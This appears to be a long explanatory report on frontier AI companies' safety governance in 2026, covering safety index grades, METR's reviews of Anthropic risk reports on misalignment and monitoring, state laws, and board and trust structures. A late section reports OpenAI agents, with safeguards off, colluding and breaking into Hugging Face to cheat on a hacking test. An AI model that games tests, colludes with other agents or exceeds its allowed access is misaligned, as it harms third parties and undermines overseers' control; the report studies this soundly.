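The letter grades make some differences look larger than they are. The Future of Life Institute uses the American scale, on which a C is worth 2.0, a C+ 2.3 and a B- 2.7, and it gives a company a letter only if the company's score reaches that letter's value. OpenAI scored 2.28, so it got a C, 0.02 short of a C+. It had a C+ in the previous edition, so its apparent fall could reflect a very small change in its score. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. If the Institute had rounded each score to the nearest letter, six of the nine companies would have moved up a step, and only Mistral would have failed.

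The written findings also make the leading companies look slightly better than the scorecard does. According to the text, no company exceeds a C- for existential safety. This is true, but the highest grade in that column of the scorecard is a D+.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that several of the reviewers were already very worried about advanced AI. They include Stuart Russell, who warned of the dangers at a United Nations conference the day before the article appeared, and David Krueger, who called the companies' lack of credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment the Institute published with the results. The Institute describes the panel as independent and says the reviewers graded against absolute standards and had to justify their grades in writing. But it keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot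 see how much the seven disagreed.

Reviewers who expect a catastrophe will probably grade every company more harshly, so Anthropic's C+ partly reflects their standards. Their fears are less likely to explain why Anthropic came first and Mistral last, but could have affected the order if the reviewers favoured companies whose leaders share their concerns. One of the Institute's criticisms of Mistral is that its leaders habitually play down the risks.

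Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and they took the last four places. They may have had little to show, or the reviewers may have had less to give credit for without their answers, and the scores can't separate these explanations. Z.ai, which did answer, scored only a hundredth of a point above Alibaba. The Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that companies had shown almost no interest in taking part at first, and he took the higher response as a sign that they cared. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies had answered for the first time in the winter 2025 edition. Tegmark also said that the survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies, though as the Institute's chair he has an interest in thinking so.

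Mistral complained that the Index penalises open models. It publishes its models' weights, so businesses that use them can add whatever safety controls they need, and it argued that models anyone can inspect are a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe. The argument has some merit, since outsiders can study open models in ways they can't study closed ones. But it doesn't explain Mistral's grade, because Z.ai and Alibaba also publish the weights of many of their models, and both scored more than twice as high. The Future of Life Institute advised Mistral to publish a safety framework, deal seriously with existential safety and improve its results on safety benchmarks. Mistral could do all of this while keeping its models open.

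A more damaging objection is that the Index rewards paperwork. Information sharing has ten of the 37 indicators, more than any other domain, and each of the top three companies got its best grade there and its worst for existential safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) noted that the grades average expert opinions and do not come from an independent audit of the companies' systems. The reviewers did try to look past the documents. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but said that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The Institute also concluded that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial behaviour. But the reviewers have no inside access and must rely heavily on the information that comes out of the companies, so the Index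 is better evidence of which companies are more open than of which are safer.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has seen more, including an unredacted draft that Anthropic shared for METR's first review of its reports, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR has since reviewed parts of the Risk Reports that Anthropic's policy now requires.

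Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company raised one of its risk ratings in the report from "very low" to "low" because its models had recently been involved in cybersecurity incidents. The report also makes eight claims to support its conclusion about misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The most important are that the models probably can't do much harm without someone noticing, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic was less sure that its safeguards would work against hidden misalignment of that kind, and called prevention only "somewhat likely".

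In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on its success in training models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

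METR can consistently agree that the risk is low for now because Anthropic's models have limited capabilities, and still reject the company's account of its safeguards. But AI models are becoming more capable, so limited capability is likely to be the first reason to stop holding. METR's agreement is therefore evidence about the models Anthropic had in July 2026, but very little evidence of where the company is heading. METR's criticism of the safeguards matters more for judging that.

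METR (2026) also agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's previous report while rejecting its argument. Anthropic had claimed in February that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the survey's sample was too small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because, by the time of its review, the model had been out for some time, METR's own tests had shown the model's limits, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated a key field of research.

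Experience after release is useful evidence, but it comes too late to inform the release decision. A company that repeatedly reaches the right answer on weak evidence may be lucky, or its staff may know more than they write down. METR's May review could not determine which was true, and the difference would matter a good deal for the next release.

Private access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that the company had left out of its public Risk Report, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar gap between the public and private accounts of research speed. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version gave a central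 estimate of just under twice as fast. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a doubling was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

Anthropic's public statement left out how close the company privately thought it might be to its early warning threshold, though the statement was not false. The threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress, and a doubling caused by automated research is also one of the conditions for the stricter duties in Anthropic's policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. SiliconANGLE quoted the public report as saying that Anthropic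 was "less confident" in its assessment that the threshold had not been met, so readers had some warning.

Anthropic deserves some credit for what it did publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for disclosing alarming facts it could have kept private. For example, it revealed that it had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that agents with access to sensitive resources had once run without monitoring or restrictions.

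Anthropic's openness makes companies hard to compare. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's pilot study of the risk from AI agents used inside AI developers, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But the detailed public criticism of risk reports is mostly about Anthropic, because it writes long ones and lets METR read the private versions. Knowing less about another company is no reason to think its monitoring is better.

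### Who pays evaluators and who controls what they publish

METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. METR (2026) said that it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement before the model's release in September 2026. Its staff relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. They also had ten business days to run a few tests of their own. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

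The terms for the misalignment review were stricter in one way, because Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of their work. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed only minor wording and some details of method, not their conclusions. They saw only the internal Risk Report and described their review as "relatively lightweight".

Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It also said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the team's risk analysis.

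METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic, which can still remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. It said that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement on points where other experts might have reached a different view.

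Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR did not deserve that trust. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It gets free use of the companies' models, which is worth money even if METR would never sell it. It also received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy, used to run Coefficient Giving. Gyges suspected that the money had been meant for METR all along but admitted he could not prove it.

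His other objections concern Anthropic's power over METR. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end METR's access whenever it likes. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

Gyges is right that METR lacks power, and the social ties would be unacceptable in a financial auditor. But his conclusion that METR cannot be a meaningful check looks too strong. He published it in September 2026, before METR called Anthropic's case on misalignment far from adequate and said the company's models might have crossed a warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would be very unlikely to have published either criticism.

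Yet in all three of these reviews of the 2026 Risk Reports, METR criticised the argument and accepted the conclusion. An honest evaluator would do this if the risk was low, but a friendly one might do it too, because finding fault with a survey is socially much easier than telling acquaintances that their product could cause a catastrophe. The pattern doesn't show which of these METR is. It would be more revealing to see what happened if METR disagreed with a conclusion Anthropic needed for a release.

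Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that better auditors would not solve the whole problem. An auditor needs a clear claim to check and an accepted way of checking it, and Cotra thinks research on losing control over AI has neither. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, for example, but it's hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. She wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that many researchers can argue over what it means. Anthropic's worry about helping its competitors is a real objection to publishing everything, especially for a company that wants AI development to slow down. But a company with something to hide would make the same objection, and only someone who has read the redacted pages can tell how many of them needed to be secret.

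### What the law now requires

American states have started to make some of these practices compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to follow a published safety framework and to publish any material change to it, with reasons, within 30 days. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and large developers must include how far outside evaluators were involved. A repeat of Google's three-week delay could therefore break the law, though a company might argue that an experimental release was only for testing.

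New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident. The Paypers, a trade publication, put the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). That is trivial for companies this large, so publicity and the threat of investigation will probably have more effect than the fine.

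To comply with California's Senate Bill 53, Anthropic wrote a "frontier compliance framework" separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticised the framework as weaker than the policy and said it placed no binding limits on how the company uses models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply, which defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of the bill when supporting AI regulation was politically risky. Both points are fair, but the arrangement leaves Anthropic's best-known promises voluntary, and few people have read the document that the state enforces.

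These state laws may not last in their present form. In October 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. It would have overridden significant parts of the state laws. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the bill better.

Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), described it as the first state law to do so. Developers can decline a review by METR, but those covered by the law will have to accept an audit. How much the public learns will depend on what the auditors may examine and publish. If they check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

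## Who can overrule the chief executive: boards, trusts and court records

An outside evaluator can criticise a company's safety case, but only someone with authority over the company can make it act on the criticism. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave some of the shareholders' power to a body whose job is to put the public first. How much protection such a body offers depends on who can remove the chief executive, who can stop a release and who can change those rules. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in November 2023 but had to reverse the decision within five days.

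### The removal of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power, but the nonprofit's board kept control. The board's duty was to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. By November 2023 it had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, who chaired it; the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; and three outsiders without shares in the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

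On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but they gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, heard only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned that day and several senior researchers followed him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

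Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the directors to take Altman back. On Sunday night the directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. On Monday, OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

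Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate and published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about product safety or the pace of development. Altman rejoined the board that month.

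Toner gave a harsher account on a podcast in May. She said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Her account conflicts less with WilmerHale's than it first appears to, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them about safety have a safety problem even if no particular product worries them.

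### What witnesses said in Musk v. OpenAI, and what the court decided

More evidence about the crisis came from a lawsuit Elon Musk filed in 2024. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, mainly claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit by turning it into a business. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

Sutskever testified under oath in a pretrial deposition in October 2025 that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, and that he had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors at their request. In its opening, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Much of the supporting material came from Murati. Sutskever also testified that during the crisis the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders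 in charge of OpenAI.

This is good evidence that the directors had more than a vague distrust of Altman, but weaker evidence that he lied. Testifying under oath gave Sutskever a strong reason to report his own beliefs and actions accurately, but some of his accusations were second-hand, and he admitted that he hadn't checked them with the people involved.

The lawsuit also revealed Brockman's private notes from 2017, in which he wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk and worried about how honest the founders were being with him. OpenAI said that Musk's lawyers had taken the notes out of context. Private notes have an advantage over testimony because the writer usually doesn't expect an opponent to read them, but they may record a passing thought the writer later rejected.

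The court settled none of this because the jury found on May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Its role was advisory (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Michigan Public, 2026), which concerned only the deadline. If Musk had sued in time, the jurors and the judge would have considered whether the co-founders misused his donations and broke their promises to him (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*). Musk vowed to appeal.

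OpenAI won the case, but no court found that its conversion was proper or that the testimony its critics cite was true. Musk also had a business reason to sue, because he owns a competitor, xAI.

### Why the board lost

Some people conclude from November 2023 that the nonprofit's formal power was worthless, others that the directors used it badly, and others that employees with valuable shares decided the outcome.

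OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court or investor overturned the decision. They gave in because the company was about to lose nearly all its staff. In his deposition, Sutskever recalled executives warning that the company would collapse without Altman, and Toner answering that this could be consistent with the mission. Her answer makes sense for a charity that thinks its own product may be dangerous. But a collapse would probably not have stopped the work. Altman and most of the staff would have continued it at Microsoft, which already had rights to OpenAI's technology and had no nonprofit board above it.

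The directors badly weakened their own position. They had a long memo and some written evidence, but gave employees only one sentence about candour. They didn't win Microsoft over in advance, and their first replacement for Altman soon sided with him. Their fear that Altman would mobilise support if he learned of their plan explains some of the secrecy, but not why they still offered no examples once he knew. A better-prepared board might have kept enough of the staff to survive.

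The employees had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. But employees who didn't care about the money could also have signed the letter because they admired Altman, distrusted directors who wouldn't explain themselves, or wanted to keep working with their colleagues. Signing also became less risky as more people signed. The letter is therefore strong evidence of what the staff would do, but poor evidence of their motives.

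The directors' poor preparation best explains why they lost so fast. But even with a better plan, staff could still have taken their knowledge to another company with plenty of computing power. A board that wants to overrule a popular chief executive needs its own information about the company, reasons it can give to employees and a successor they will work for. Whether a board has these is a more demanding test of a governance structure than whether its charter lets it dismiss the chief executive.

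### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could legally object because they protect charitable assets. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with them, and completed a revised version on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest.

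The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can remove them at any time. Those directors can dismiss Altman, so the Foundation could have him removed by replacing any who refused. Both attorneys general attached conditions before agreeing not to oppose the plan. On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general in advance of significant changes to its governance, which gives them time to go to court but no power to veto the changes.

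The conditions also strengthened the Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, Altman was one of its leaders and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair later that year, and Altman left the committee. Since the restructuring, the committee has belonged to the Foundation, and it can halt releases that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays, but he would not say whether it had ever done so. If it has not, it may have had no reason to, or it may be unwilling to confront management, and confidentiality prevents outsiders from finding out which.

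When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter, including Altman, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. The Foundation would therefore have had little independence from the company it was supposed to supervise. The attorneys general gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who were not on the company's board.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee. He led OpenAI's work on alignment before founding the Alignment Research Center and advising the US government on AI standards. The Foundation announced that he would be a non-voting observer at the company, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. He and Kolter, who has the same arrangement, can hear what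 management tells the company's directors but can vote only at the Foundation.

Christiano's appointment fills a gap that was obvious in 2023, because he can judge technical safety arguments without relying on Altman's staff to explain them. But two specialists can replace OpenAI Group's directors only if they persuade enough of the Foundation's other directors, most of whom have also served on the company's board.

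Most decisions never reach the Foundation. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of employees, reviews a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, then makes a recommendation. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he chooses makes the final decision. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the group. The Foundation's committee can still stop a release that the group opposed if it learns of the disagreement in time and is willing to act. It would be much more likely to do so if every override went to it automatically, with the group's reasons attached.

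### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, built a different structure. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which gives it no share of the profits but lets it elect directors. The number of directors it could elect was to increase gradually, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors to be able to balance profit against the public good when their decisions would have effects far beyond Anthropic. The trustees choose their own successors.

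AI Lab Watch, a website that assessed AI companies' safety practices, suspected that the trust was much weaker than it looked. Anthropic had said that large enough supermajorities of its stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but had not published the percentages. A few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might have been able to reach them. If so, the trustees might avoid doing anything those investors disliked, even if nobody ever used the power. The only convincing reason AI Lab Watch could think of for keeping the details secret was that they would make Anthropic look bad.

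An Anthropic employee told later critics it was false that the company's leaders controlled board appointments. He wrote that the trust could appoint a majority of the board, and that removing this right would require either the trust's approval or amendments that would be extremely difficult to make. He added that the trustees receive safety reports before a release. He thought many critics knew too little about how boards normally work, and that it was sensible to take a few months to find a good director.

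One critic accepted most of this but was not reassured. He thought executives could strongly influence appointments if the trustees relied on their advice. The trustees had other jobs and had been slow to fill seats. He suggested that they work full time or employ a safety researcher whom Anthropic could not dismiss. He also pointed to a 2024 Time article reporting that the company's general counsel had reassured investors that a crisis like OpenAI's could not happen at Anthropic. The employee said the article was wrong about several things. If Anthropic did give investors that assurance, it was hard to reconcile with telling the public that the trust could act independently.

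The charter in force before Anthropic sold shares to the public supported what the employee said about formal power. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found nothing in the charter that let stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of stockholder. Anthropic also had to notify the trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But loops presumed that stockholders could still dissolve the trust under the trust's governing agreement, which was not public.

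Under the charter, a single vacancy could also deprive the trust of its majority on the board. The trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats, but in early October 2026 it had filled only three, because one of its directors, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May. Stockholders had elected the other three directors, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. The trust's directors could therefore not outvote the rest, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could usually break a tie. He could not have done so in a vote on his own dismissal, because he would have had a conflict of interest, but a tied vote would presumably have left him in his job anyway.

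In securities filings later that month, Anthropic confirmed that the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. It also created a single Class F share, held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders, with 50.1% of the vote on general matters. Anthropic warned that buyers of ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders. The Class F share keeps its voting power however much of their own stock the founders give away. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, it lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If a majority of the founders can't agree how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders.

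Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) showed from the final prospectus that by the time trading began in November, the general vote elected three directors and the trust elected four. One of the trust's four seats needs further approval, so the trust may be able to fill only three of the seven on its own. Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no general vote.

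AI Lab Watch was therefore right that others could overrule the trust, but big investors no longer look like the people to worry about. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees joined them. Employees other than the founders receive a separate class of stock, Class E, which votes only on certain limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the people most likely to side with Amodei in a dispute could lawfully vote to overrule the body that is supposed to check him, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign.

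A good argument for this arrangement is that the founders and employees may care more about the mission than future trustees, who might become complacent or take advice from the wrong people. An override also lets the company deal with trustees who behave irresponsibly. But it is useful only if the founders' judgement is sound, and the trust exists partly to guard against failures in that judgement.

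The trust also shares some of the limits of OpenAI's old board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) noted that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Their influence comes mainly from the directors they choose and the advice they give. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as able to block important decisions. This is best understood as a power to act through its directors, who could vote against a release or dismiss the chief executive.

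Anthropic's filing calls for trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four in office that October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. None is mainly known for work on AI safety. The trust lost a specialist in that field when Christiano, one of the original trustees, left in 2024, while OpenAI now has that kind of specialist. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

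The independence of Anthropic's trust from management has also come into question. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests he acted improperly. But trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the hope of a well-paid job there would be one. A rule barring Anthropic from hiring trustees for several years after they leave the trust would be a simple fix.

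### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have nothing like OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose management can replace DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Alphabet's board oversees that management, and the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of shareholder votes. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not tell which internal body, if any, could halt a release independently of the executives.

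Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive, and holds about 60% of its votes. The directors could dismiss him, but he could then replace them. Musk controls and runs xAI. The company started as a benefit corporation in Nevada and, CNBC later reported, gave up that status in 2024, the year Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The Institute's reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a breach of its risk thresholds to a decision about release.

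| Company | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can stop a release | Who can change these rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, which the Foundation appoints | Altman or his delegate; the Foundation's safety committee | Mainly the Foundation, after notice to two attorneys general |
| Anthropic | The board, most of which the trust elects | Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board above them | The board for the safety policy; founders and employees together for the trust, on Mowshowitz's reading |
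| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management and board | Executives; no clearly independent body | Alphabet's board, which Page and Brin can replace |
| Meta | The board in law, but Zuckerberg can replace it | Zuckerberg and the executives under him | Zuckerberg, through his votes |
| xAI | Musk | Musk | Musk |

Concentrated control can help safety. Zuckerberg could delay a model for a year without fear that shareholders would remove him, while a chief executive with ordinary investors might lose the job. Page and Brin could protect Hassabis in the same way if he wanted to be cautious. But if the chief executive of Meta or xAI didn't want a delay, only a court or a regulator could force one.

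## What companies did when safety was costly

A board's power to stop a release is of little use if nobody at the company is willing to accept the consequences of stopping. In 2026 several companies had to decide whether to accept consequences of this kind. Between them, they paused training, cancelled a model, turned down a government's terms and admitted embarrassing failures. All of these actions had drawbacks for the companies, but they also stood to gain from some of them.

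### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) described a break-in that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish. The company reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, and the models had attacked Hugging Face to find a way to cheat on the test. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm.

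OpenAI admitted its models' involvement soon after discovering it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that staff linked the breach to the company's models on July 20, and that the company told Hugging Face and the public by the next day. But staying silent would have been very risky, because Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement and was reconstructing the attack.

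Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked another company until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. An OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp how serious it was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored the models' reasoning during these tests. It estimated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

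The public learned this gradually. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" and said its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. It did not mention the warning signs from May. A week later it added some details. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared these unfavourably with the victim's much fuller account.

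OpenAI then let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI and were not paid. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in the data. It could redact anything that was not public, but the investigators said that, apart from the redactions they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

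OpenAI also let the outsiders examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. This excluded the missed warnings in May and the week after July 13, when the agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. The outsiders could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or repair plans either. They could therefore explain how the agents had behaved, but not judge whether managers should have stopped the agents sooner.

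According to Fortune (2026), the outsiders' report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's own technical report was 37. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, was disappointed by how little OpenAI's report reflected on the company's decisions and safety culture. OpenAI was probably not interested only in limiting the damage, since it let independent researchers publish so much about its models' misconduct, but it reserved the most embarrassing questions about its management for itself.

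### The training pause

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company estimated that its new monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. It wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no dollar figure. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

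OpenAI slowed down because of the breach and because of Astra, a forthcoming model that had not taken part in the attack. The company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, which required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had voluntarily shared its plans with the White House.

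If Astra was the main reason for the pause, OpenAI kept a written promise when doing so was expensive, six months after Anthropic had dropped its own general promise to pause. Helen Toner called the pause a positive sign, even though she had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. But if the breach was the main reason, OpenAI was largely repairing systems it could not safely use. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman had said that the breach forced OpenAI to pause training.

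OpenAI also had business reasons to look careful. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort but said that more of its researchers would have left if it had not paused. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that had required it to slow down.

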